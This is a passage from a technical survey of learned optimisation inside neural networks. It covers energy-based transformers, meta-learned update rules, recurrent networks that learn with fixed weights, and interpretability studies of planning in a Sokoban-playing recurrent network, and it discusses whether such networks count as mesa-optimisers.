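*Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) notes that, on sequences, iterative amortized inference resembles a Kalman filter, a classical method that predicts the next state and then corrects that prediction using new data. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2018 paper, connects this kind of inference with in-context learning.

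### A learned landscape with an ordinary step

Much of the recent work has gone the other way, training the objective and keeping a standard step. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained a transformer to take a context x and a candidate prediction ŷ and output one number, the energy, which should be low when the two fit together. To make a prediction, the program starts from a random ŷ and repeats

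ŷᵢ₊₁ = ŷᵢ − α ∇E(x, ŷᵢ)

The outer loop compares the final ŷ with the correct answer and adjusts the energy function. The step is ordinary gradient descent. One variant also learned the step size α, but the variant built to benefit from extra steps did not learn it.

Training used only two or three steps because longer runs were unstable. On a test of matching brackets, taking more steps after training improved perplexity by 7.19%. The gain rose to 18.7% when the model also refined several candidates and kept the one with the lowest energy. Training without randomising α reduced these figures to −1.47% and 0.19%. Gradient descent was the same with and without randomisation, so the benefit of extra steps depended on how training had shaped the energy.

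A hand-picked step size also constrains what the network learns. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) uses 40 steps in training and a step size of 500, chosen by experiment. With a small step size, the network had to produce very large gradients to move a sample far enough in the available steps, which made training unstable.

In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and Saha (2025) built a language model whose tokens move over an energy landscape as it runs. They proved that under certain conditions this movement is gradient descent, but the models that met those conditions weren't necessarily the best. Predictive coding networks, by contrast, update their hidden activations by plain gradient descent. In the version described in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025), each layer's activations receive one correction from their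 own prediction error and another from the error they cause in the layer below. These corrections correspond to the two terms of the evidence lower bound.

### Gradient steps on a language model's hidden states

The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) uses the term inference-time latent optimisation for methods that adjust a model's internal state while it is in use, usually with the weights frozen. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) treats a hidden state h much as Putzky and Welling's field treats an unknown image. Starting from the hidden state the model first computed, the method takes gradient steps to maximise log p(c | h) + log p(h), where c is the condition that the model should reason step by step. The designers wrote this objective, and the update rule is ordinary differentiation.

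Other methods score the answer with a reward and estimate which change to the hidden states would raise it. In *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) the reward is the model's own confidence. The program adds random noise to a set of vectors H to get a candidate A, measures the reward R, and makes the update

H ← H + η R (A − H)/σ²

so vectors move further towards candidates that score well. This is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient rule from 1992. *Seek in the Dark* (2025) presents a related method, LatentSeek, which changes the hidden states that the model is about to turn into words.

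*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen et al., 2026) instead changes hidden states halfway up the network, where every later word can depend on them. It starts from the hidden states of a short phrase that tells the model to think step by step, and updates them with standard policy-gradient steps. Across five language models and three reasoning benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 62.0% with the extra phrase alone. Random changes to the phrase's hidden states raised it to 64.2%, and changes along the reward gradient raised it to 66.6%. The direction of the gradient therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 6.1 points gained, and random changes account for 2.2. An improvement after optimisation is weak evidence about the update rule unless it has been compared with the effect of random changes.

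In *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) return to the evidence lower bound but deliberately train no network to infer the latent variables. Their small language model writes a solution guided by a latent vector, takes 16 Adam steps to fit the vector more closely to that solution, and writes again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 30 rounds raised accuracy from 25.9% to 31.5%. The program keeps the most likely solution it has written, so part of the gain may come from having more solutions to choose from. Kong and colleagues also warn that likelihood is a good guide to correctness only if the training data are mostly correct. With poor data, the same steps could lead the model towards common mistakes.

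### Where the objective comes from

The learned rules of 2017 and 2018 are the most literal examples of a network trained to optimise activations. In their standard forms, the designers chose the objective, either a likelihood or an evidence lower bound, and code outside the step network computed its gradient. Training found a good way to use that gradient. The results are strong evidence that a network can learn an effective update rule for activations, but they provide little evidence about whether it would form its own objective.

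The prior hidden in a recurrent inference machine's learned update step complicates this a little. In the two-pixel example, someone who read only the handwritten likelihood would wrongly expect (4, 4), because the prior also affects the answer. To know what such a system is effectively optimising, one has to study the learned rule as well as the formula whose gradient it receives.

An energy-based transformer learns the objective it minimises, and a more extensive search can expose faults in that objective. Gladstone and colleagues found that with little training data, choosing the lowest-energy prediction from ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two, probably because the larger search had found bad predictions with low energy. More training data reduced the problem. In this model, engineers wrote the search procedure and training produced the objective, whereas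 Marino's team did the reverse. A recurrent network that receives only examples or rewards, with no gradient to follow, has to learn both the objective and the search procedure.

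## Recurrent networks that learn while their weights stay fixed

A recurrent network with frozen weights can still store new information in its hidden state. If the weights encode an update rule for that state, the network can keep learning new tasks for as long as it runs.

### Turning a weight into a signal

Take the smallest possible learner, a single connection that multiplies its input x by a weight w. If the correct output is y, a gradient step on half the squared error gives the new weight

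w + η(y − wx)x

The same number can instead be stored as an activation. A unit that feeds its output back to itself through a connection of strength 1 keeps its value, s, until something adds to it. One fixed part of the network multiplies s by x to produce the output, and another computes η(y − sx)x and adds it to s. If the true function is y = 2x, η is 0.5 and every input is 1, then s goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, exactly as the weight would have, without any connection changing.

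Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use. As a demonstration they converted a network that learns by backpropagation into a fixed-weight one. (Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients in a network with several layers, by passing the output error back from layer to layer.)

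Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) designed four such networks by hand in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*. Two had backpropagation built into their weights, and the other two used a more efficient rule, also based on gradient descent, that the researchers found by varying the wiring. All four could learn both Boolean and continuous functions. Small errors in most of the weights did little harm, but the storage loops had to be accurate to within 0.5%. The example above suggests why, since a loop of strength 0.99 would keep only 37% of its value after 100 steps.

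The 1999 paper compares these loops to short-term memory. *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* makes a similar point about brains. Brains can learn from a single trial, although the known rules for changing connections between neurons need many repetitions. Experiments suggest that brains also store new information in the changing activity of their networks.

### Training a network to learn new functions

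In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) trained the weights instead of designing them by hand. They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one, so ordinary gradient descent on the weights should improve it. They gave a fuller account in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), with Hochreiter as first author, which later papers usually cite for the method.

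The important change was to train on examples from many functions instead of the usual one, so the weights had to encode a way of learning functions. One set contained the 16 Boolean functions of two arguments, such as AND, OR and XOR. The training data went through 100 instances of these functions in random order, with 256 random pairs of arguments for each.

At each step the network received three numbers: the two current arguments and the correct output for the previous pair. It needed the previous output to learn. For any pair of arguments, exactly 8 of the 16 functions output 1 and 8 output 0, so a network with no information about earlier answers could do no better than output 0.5 every time. The current answer could not be an input, because the network could copy it. Since each answer arrived one step late, the network also had to hold the previous pair in its hidden state until then.

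After training, the network learned a new Boolean function in about ten steps. This is close to the limit, because it takes 8.3 random draws on average for all four possible pairs of arguments to appear. The method was probably nothing like gradient descent. The memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the 16 functions, which suggests that the network was identifying which of these known functions had produced the answers. Younger and his co-authors noted that such a code works only for small sets of functions.

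On a harder set of quadratic functions of two variables, each with six random coefficients, the network needed about 35 examples. Six exact examples can in principle determine six coefficients, so the learned rule was quick but well short of optimal. The network's memory cells held continuous values, along with a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken. The researchers believed that the network used this signal to give early errors more influence. If so, it had learned something like the falling learning rate that engineers often program.

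Younger and colleagues tried several architectures, and only the LSTM was fully successful. They attributed this to its memory loops, which have a strength of exactly 1, and to the gates that learn when to keep new information out of those loops. Learning to learn was slow, however, and training on the quadratic functions took 25,000 passes through the data.

### Learning from rewards

A network trained in this way is given the correct answer after every step, whereas a reinforcement learning agent finds out only how well its own choice turned out, so it also has to explore. In November 2016, Duan and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning with RL², as did Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both groups replaced the previous target in the network's input with the previous action and the reward that followed it. When Wang and colleagues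 removed only the reward from the input, performance fell to chance.

An RL² agent's hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new environment begins. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that training on the total reward from all the episodes makes exploration worthwhile without anyone programming the agent to explore, because what it discovers early can earn reward later.

The simplest test is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. If all probabilities were equally likely at the start and an arm has paid out on 3 of 4 pulls, the best estimate of its probability is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. An untried arm's estimate is only 0.5, but it may turn out to be better, and trying it is worth more when many pulls remain. The hidden state therefore has to store the equivalent of a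 record of each arm's wins and losses.

Duan and colleagues compared their agent with hand-designed algorithms for this problem. Thompson sampling draws a plausible probability for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index is optimal for an endless series of pulls in which later rewards count for less, though in practice it has to be approximated. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 problems.

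| Problem | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 5 arms | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did very well on short problems, where most classical methods are at some disadvantage because they aim at long-run performance. It fell clearly behind with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it performed as well as the Gittins method. The network could therefore have run a better learning procedure than the one that training on reward found. For inner optimisers, this means that a network's ability to represent a learning procedure does not guarantee that training will find it.

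The team also tested RL² in mazes, with only camera images as input. The agent had two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same place both times. In new small mazes, successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Training the weights took up to 5,000 updates, yet the trained agent could use what it had found in a new maze after one episode. It did not do so reliably, and in 8% of small mazes the second route was longer than the first. Sometimes the agent searched again as if it had never found the target. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

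### One small network in thousands of places

A recurrent network with 1,000 units has only 1,000 numbers in its hidden state but about a million weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, argue that a general learning rule needs a small set of weights to encode it and a large state to hold what it learns. With a million weights, the network can memorise solutions to its training tasks and then fail on different ones.

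Their method, Variable Shared Meta Learning (VSML), uses the same tiny LSTM over and over, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues did. To classify images, it puts one copy at every connection between a pixel a and a class b. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, this makes 7,840 copies. Each copy has its own state, which it updates by

s_ab ← f(s_ab, u_a, v_b)

Here u_a is a message from the input side and v_b is a message from the output side. Each copy also sends messages in both directions, and messages with the same destination are added or averaged. In a network with several layers, the forward messages from one layer are the input to the next. About 2,400 shared weights control some 257,200 state values.

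After each prediction, ordinary code computes the error at the output and feeds it in as a backward message. This error is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, which for the usual classification loss is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The system therefore receives a gradient only for its ten outputs, and nothing outside the system computes how the loss depends on the states. By contrast, the LSTM optimiser of 2016 received a gradient for every number it had to change.

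Backpropagation fits this layout because each connection needs only local information. Suppose that one number in a copy's state acts as a weight of 0.5, and the copy receives an input of 2 and later an error of 0.4. (This leaves out the nonlinear function.) It should do the following:

- send 0.5 × 2 = 1 forward
- send 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 backward
- with a learning rate of 0.1, change its stored weight to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.42

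An LSTM can approximate all three calculations, because its gates multiply one signal by another.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested this by training the shared weights to imitate backpropagation. They ran an ordinary network on MNIST digits and taught the LSTM to reproduce its outputs, its backward errors and its changes to weights and biases. Then they ran the LSTM on its own, starting from an untrained state. It reached 90% test accuracy on MNIST without a hidden layer and 87% with one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures not used in the imitation, it reached 80% and 76%.

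Real gradient descent did better than the imitation. Small errors in the imitation can add up, especially with a hidden layer, where the loss eventually started to rise. The researchers also helped the imitation a good deal by storing the forward activations and feeding them back in when needed, keeping only the two state numbers that stood for the weight and the bias, and averaging these over batches of 64 images. The experiment shows that recurrent dynamics can approximate backpropagation, but not that training would produce backpropagation unless the network was trained to imitate it.

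### Weight or activation

Kirsch and Schmidhuber give several correct descriptions of VSML. In one, VSML is a single large recurrent network. Its weight matrix, which they write out exactly, is mostly zeros and repeats the same few values everywhere else. On this description the weights are frozen, and the system stores everything it learns about a new dataset in its activations.

The same system is also an ordinary classifier that maps pixels to classes, with the states s_ab as its weights. In this description, its weights change with every image. It can equally be described as thousands of small networks that send one another messages, and the computation is the same under each description.

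Whether a system updates its weights or its activations can therefore depend on how someone draws its diagram, but the diagram does not affect which numbers change as the system runs. In VSML, about 2,400 fixed numbers hold the learning rule, and a hundred times as many changing numbers hold what the rule has learned.

### Rules that nobody specified

In their main experiment, the researchers gave the system no learning algorithm to imitate. They started the states at random, showed the network 500 MNIST images one at a time, and scored it on the sum of its prediction losses. Like Celo2's, the outer loop compared random variations of the shared weights. It ran for 10,000 steps, with 1,024 variations per step.

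The resulting rule learned MNIST considerably faster at first than gradient descent that also used one image at a time. It then learned Fashion-MNIST with no change to the shared weights, though it finished slightly behind gradient descent. A standard LSTM trained the same way did badly on the new dataset.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also trained rules on several datasets and tested them on others. Two of the tests didn't use images: one had random inputs with random labels, and in the other the label was the sign of the sum of the inputs. VSML learned both, while an ordinary LSTM and two systems with fast weights or external memory did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. A random linear transformation had also scrambled the pixels of many training images. A rule that works on scrambled images can't rely on stored knowledge of what digits look like, so this is good evidence that training had found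 a fairly general way to learn.

VSML's generality was a disadvantage on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and VSML learned more slowly than the less general systems.

To see how the rule worked, the researchers showed it 20 digits, with each image appearing twice in a row. When VSML got an image wrong the first time, it almost always got it right the second time, with high confidence. Gradient descent did not, even with other learning rates or several steps per image. It either learned much more slowly or forgot earlier examples. The learned rule seems to associate an image with its label almost immediately, and the associations carry over to new images.

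The learned rule led at first, but gradient descent overtook it over a run of 12,000 images. The outer loop had scored only the first 500 predictions, so training did not reward improvement after that. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggested resuming training from saved states, much as Huang and colleagues later did for Celo2. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also describe their work as a proof of concept on small problems. The main system had only one layer, so its rule did not have to pass errors back through hidden layers, which is the hard part of backpropagation. A convolutional version with two layers performed about as well on the same datasets.

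### Backpropagation as one rule among many

Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, took a more structured approach. They observed that during backpropagation each neuron effectively has two states. One is its activation h. The other is a feedback signal d, which records how the loss changes with the neuron's input. The weight from neuron i to neuron j then changes by

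−η dⱼ hᵢ

which is a product of one number from each end of the connection. Small matrices of zeros and ones can specify which state goes into each part of the calculation. Once backpropagation is written in this form, it is natural to let training choose the entries.

The researchers call the set of entries a genome. With two states per neuron, it consists of four 2-by-2 matrices and four single numbers, or 20 values. Every neuron in every layer uses the same genome. The family they trained also has separate forward and backward weights, and it adds to the feedback signal at a point where backpropagation multiplies it. Weights change during the inner loop, as in ordinary training, while the genome stays fixed. The last layer receives feedback of 1 or −1 for each class, so the inner loop needs neither a gradient nor a loss function. The outer loop uses a loss or accuracy to choose the genome.

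A genome with four states per neuron, trained on MNIST, also worked on handwritten letters and Fashion-MNIST. It learned faster than gradient descent at first, but gradient descent caught up after about 100 steps and kept improving. As with VSML, the outer loop had covered only short runs, in this case up to 50 steps. Genomes trained on networks with two hidden layers diverged when used to train networks with four, but one trained on networks with four worked on networks with ten. In a comparison of eight variants, a simple one that started close to backpropagation tended to do best.

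Sandler and colleagues checked whether their learned rule could be gradient descent on some unknown loss. If each weight's update is the slope of a single loss, then for any two weights w₁ and w₂, the effect of w₂ on the update of w₁ must equal the effect of w₁ on the update of w₂, because both are the same second derivative. A rule that changes w₁ in proportion to w₂, and w₂ in proportion to −w₁, fails this test because the two effects have opposite signs. It moves the weights in a circle, and a loss cannot keep falling along a path that returns to its starting point.

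The learned rule also failed. In a network with 204 weights that was learning a Boolean function, many pairs of effects differed by more than numerical error could explain. The rule therefore cannot be plain gradient descent on any loss, though it could still be a preconditioned version, which rescales or mixes the gradient's directions before each step. There may also be some quantity that never rises as the network learns. But a rule can evidently learn well without following the gradient of any loss. The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires the system to explicitly represent an objective, and for such a rule it is hard to say what that objective is, if there is one.

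## Planning by improving an internal plan

A network can also hold a plan, a sequence of future actions, in its activations and revise it before acting. In Universal Planning Networks, engineers built in the revision procedure. The best evidence that ordinary training can produce such a procedure comes from a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Gradient descent on actions

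Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues designed *Universal Planning Networks* for simulated robots that receive a picture of the goal. The network has two trained parts. An encoder f turns a picture into a latent state of 128 numbers. A dynamics model g takes a latent state and an action, such as a set of motor forces, and predicts the next latent state. Given a picture o of the current scene and a picture o* of the goal, the planner works as follows:

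1. Encode both pictures: x₀ = f(o) and x* = f(o*).
2. Fill the plan a₁, …, a_T with random numbers between −1 and 1.
3. Predict where the plan leads by computing xⱼ = g(xⱼ₋₁, aⱼ) for each action in turn.
4. Measure how far the last predicted state is from the goal: D = ‖x_T − x*‖².
5. Move every action a little way down the gradient: aⱼ ← aⱼ − α ∂D/∂aⱼ.
6. Go back to step 3, and return the plan after 40 rounds.

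Suppose the latent state is a position on a line and each action adds its value to that position. The robot is at 0, the goal is at 4, and the plan has two actions, both 0 at first. The predicted end point misses by 4, so the derivative of D with respect to each action is −8. With α = 0.1, both actions become 0.8 and the predicted end point moves to 1.6. The next two rounds move it to 2.56 and then 3.136. The robot hasn't moved yet, and no weight has changed.

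The outer loop does not directly train the network to make D small, or to predict the future accurately. It compares the finished plan with the actions e₁, …, e_T of an expert who reached the same goal:

L = ‖a₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖a_T − e_T‖²

It then backpropagates this imitation loss through all 40 rounds of planning and adjusts f and g so that gradient descent on D produces the expert's actions. Training does not change the update in step 5, which the engineers wrote with a step size of 0.5 in the first round and 0.25 after that. They also had to replace the squared distance with a Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, because the planning error otherwise rose as training went on.

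When the robot is in use, it can stop after the first action of its plan, look again and make a new plan. This lets it reach goals that take more steps than the plans it practised on.

### A learned measure of distance

The researchers compared the planner with two imitation learners that had no planning procedure. One chose each action directly from the images, and the other was a recurrent network that produced a sequence of actions. The planner did better than both when trained on the same demonstrations, although the recurrent network did almost as well when it had more demonstrations.

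More planning also helped. On a task where a jointed arm had to reach new goals among new arrangements of obstacles, a planner trained on 20,000 demonstrations succeeded 38.1% of the time with 40 rounds of planning and 64.44% with 160. Doubling the demonstrations while keeping 40 rounds raised the success rate to 64.78%, so quadrupling the planning helped about as much as doubling the data. The expert succeeded 73.12% of the time.

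The gains continued far beyond the 40 rounds used in training, which suggests that D is a good guide to what the robot should do. Unlike ordinary distance, D took account of obstacles, so for the arm it was larger for some places just below the starting position than for others further away above it. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019) builds on this design and describes it as learning a latent distance metric.

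Srinivas's team then used the learned distance as a reward for new agents that had no planner. On one difficult arrangement of obstacles with varying goals, agents trained by reinforcement learning on this reward succeeded 71.12% of the time. None of the alternatives, including the expert and the planner itself, exceeded 51.1%. A distance learned from a simple point robot also worked as a reward for a four-legged robot that had to walk around obstacles.

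Engineers wrote the optimisation procedure and training shaped the objective, as with the energy-based transformer. One would have to study the trained encoder and dynamics model to find out which outcomes D favours.

### A puzzle player with no planner built in

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on this game with ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure.

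Their architecture, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a hidden state with the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers from those at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick, and the hidden state carries over from one move to the next.

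After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. Several designs with planning machinery did much worse. For example, ATreeC, a close relative of the tree planner TreeQN, solved 57%. But a large feedforward network solved 96%, so a high score doesn't show that a network plans.

Guez and colleagues found better evidence by making the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept processing the same image. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM whose hidden state had no spatial layout did not improve. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

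Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: generalising to new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra computation time. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside the system, so these results could not settle whether the network was an optimiser.

### Reading the plan

Two groups later trained their own DRC networks and looked for plans in the activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from the activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of intended routes.

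A probe can do well by computing the answer itself. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues used probes with only 160 parameters, each given just the 32 activations at one square in one layer. These did far better than probes given the board instead. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found much the same in a separately trained network. On difficult levels, their probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

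The plan also improves while the network runs. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, and found that the probes' predictions got better over that time. By itself, this shows only that the activations settle on what the agent will eventually do, which could be a mistake. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the routes also grew longer during thinking time, and that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the network solved only with these extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

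In individual levels, Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the plan that can be read from its activations. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the first move of the long route at the appropriate square. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the rate for random directions of similar size in brackets.

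| What the intervention changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6 (33.7) | 90.1 (29.8) | 98.8 (27.8) |
| The path of a box | 56.2 (31.5) | 72.7 (30.9) | 80.6 (4.1) |

These were 200 levels made from 25 hand-drawn layouts of each type. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change single moves on standard difficult levels. Their changes to the planned direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success meant that any of the three other directions worked without an obvious dead end. When they stopped intervening after imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed that, so it evidently keeps revising its plan as it plays.

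A probe can predict behaviour well from activations that have little influence on that behaviour. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3, but changing the activations along the probe's directions altered the agent's move only 7.1% of the time.

### Pacing

An agent that benefits from extra thinking time might learn to create it. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level.

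The plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, with an F1 score of 51.1 compared with 68.1 at matched moments outside cycles. It then improved 60% faster per step. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the agent was about to start a cycle, the researchers made it stand still instead for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

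Some cycles may still be accidents, but together these tests are good evidence that most of them give the network time to plan. The agent learned to pause from the game's ordinary reward alone, presumably because a few wasted steps reduce that reward less than an irreversible mistake does.

Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps of early training and found that the clarity of its plans and its gain from thinking time rose together. This fits the idea that the plans cause the gain, though the network was also improving in other ways over the same period.

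### How the route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the process to the weights. They found that the network stores its routes more simply than the probes had suggested. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 channels, or 96 in total, and 59 of these carry the plan. A high value in a "push right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

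The weights between the channels build a route in stages. First, weights that process the picture activate squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend each route from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections for turns are weaker, which favours straight lines. The network adds negative values at walls and other obstacles, and the same weights carry these values back along the route, so a route that leads to a dead end weakens. If two directions are active at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one dominates.

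The researchers tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route soon displaced the other, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. An explanation that predicts which weights to change, and by how much, is much better supported than one that rests on a probe.

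The explanation is still partial. The analysis focuses on one network, although the main components also appeared in four others with different random seeds, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

### Other agents

Later work suggests that this gradual improvement isn't limited to the DRC. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained related Sokoban networks that make only one pass per move. They applied Bush and colleagues' probes to a two-layer and a four-layer network. The two-layer network's plan was less complete at first but caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks performed almost equally well. Planning that isn't finished in one move can evidently continue during the next.

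*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly until its choice of action barely changes. The designers imposed the repetition, but not a method of planning. In Sokoban, the network succeeded about twice as often as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many parameters. Probes could predict the best future pushes more accurately after each repetition, and in levels that it solved, the network used more repetitions when more pushes remained. Better predictions from a probe are weaker evidence than a successful intervention, as the DRC's agent-direction probe shows.

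*HRM-Agent* (2025) compared two versions of a recurrent agent in changing mazes, one that kept its latent state between moves and one that reset it. The state settled faster in the version that kept it. This would be expected if the saved state contained a route that needed only small changes, but other kinds of useful memory could have the same effect.

AI agents have also repeated some of the analysis. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' results. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings in Bush and colleagues' paper. It did best on probing, had more trouble with interventions, and missed that routes grow from both ends. The paper had been public for over a year,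 so the underlying models may have seen it in training. That can't fully explain the team's success, because other systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

### How much this resembles gradient descent

The Sokoban network and the Universal Planning Network both hold a candidate plan in their activations and repeatedly apply the same update to it. Each update makes a limited change that tends to improve the plan, so extra updates help. These properties are enough to call the learned process iterative improvement.

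In a Universal Planning Network, ordinary code computes how D would change with each action. Nobody has located a comparable calculation in the Sokoban network, and extending, erasing and suppressing routes can explain the improvement without one, so there is not enough evidence to call its planning gradient descent. The process looks more like a classical search from both ends, except that it keeps a continuous value at each square instead of a list. Showing that the plan improves at every tick wouldn't establish gradient descent, because plans also improve steadily under many other methods. A better test would be the one Sandler and colleagues used on their learned rule, which checks whether the updates could be the gradient of any single function.

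The network's objective is also unclear. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the path channels work somewhat like a value function, an estimate of how good each move would be. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network chooses the stronger route. But the path channels don't record a route's length, and a true value function would score longer routes lower because every step reduces the agent's reward.

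The agent still tends to take the shorter route, because that route usually connects first. Suppose one route has 6 squares and another has 10, and each grows by one square per tick from both ends. The short route joins up after 3 ticks and suppresses the long one before it can join up, which would take 5. No part of the network has to compare the two lengths. The preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of the planning process, and it can fail when something changes which route connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

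In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the one with the highest value. They found no record of a plan's overall value, and the network did not need more thinking time on levels that required more work from A*, a standard search algorithm. The later paper describes competition between routes, but the routes compete through activations at individual squares, not through scores for whole plans.

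Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2025 that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and therefore that such agents exist. The evidence that it plans is strong. Whether it meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser depends on whether values spread across a board, together with a preference built into how fast routes grow, count as an explicitly represented objective.

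## Transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples

It is hard to test whether the Sokoban network plans by gradient descent, because nobody has written down a function whose gradient it might be following. Linear regression is much easier to study because the loss, its gradient and the exact solution can each be written in one line, and researchers can compare all three with what a trained network computes.

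Linear regression uses example pairs (x, y) to find weights w for which w · x predicts y. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the version that most later work uses. For every prompt, a program draws a new random w, generates pairs from it and adds a query, an input whose y is missing. The outer loop trains a transformer to predict the missing y. Since w changes with every prompt, the network can't store it in its trained weights and has to infer it from the examples. Standard transformers predicted the missing y about as accurately as ordinary least squares, the classical method that picks the w with the smallest total squared error.

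This training directly rewards learning from examples, as did the training of Younger and colleagues' recurrent networks. The experiments can therefore show which learning procedure a network acquires, but not whether it would acquire one without that direct reward.

### One gradient step as one layer of attention

Consider a linear model y = Wx whose loss is half the total squared error on the examples:

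L(W) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)²

One gradient step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ) xᵢᵀ

and therefore changes the prediction for a query input x_q by

ΔW x_q = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ) (xᵢ · x_q)

In linear regression, one step of gradient descent changes the prediction for a query input by a sum over the examples, multiplied by the learning rate η. Each example contributes its current error multiplied by the dot product of its input and the query input. Linear self-attention computes a sum of the same form, Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q). The two results are equal if the keys kᵢ are the example inputs, the values vᵢ are the errors, q is the query input and the layer multiplies its sum by η.

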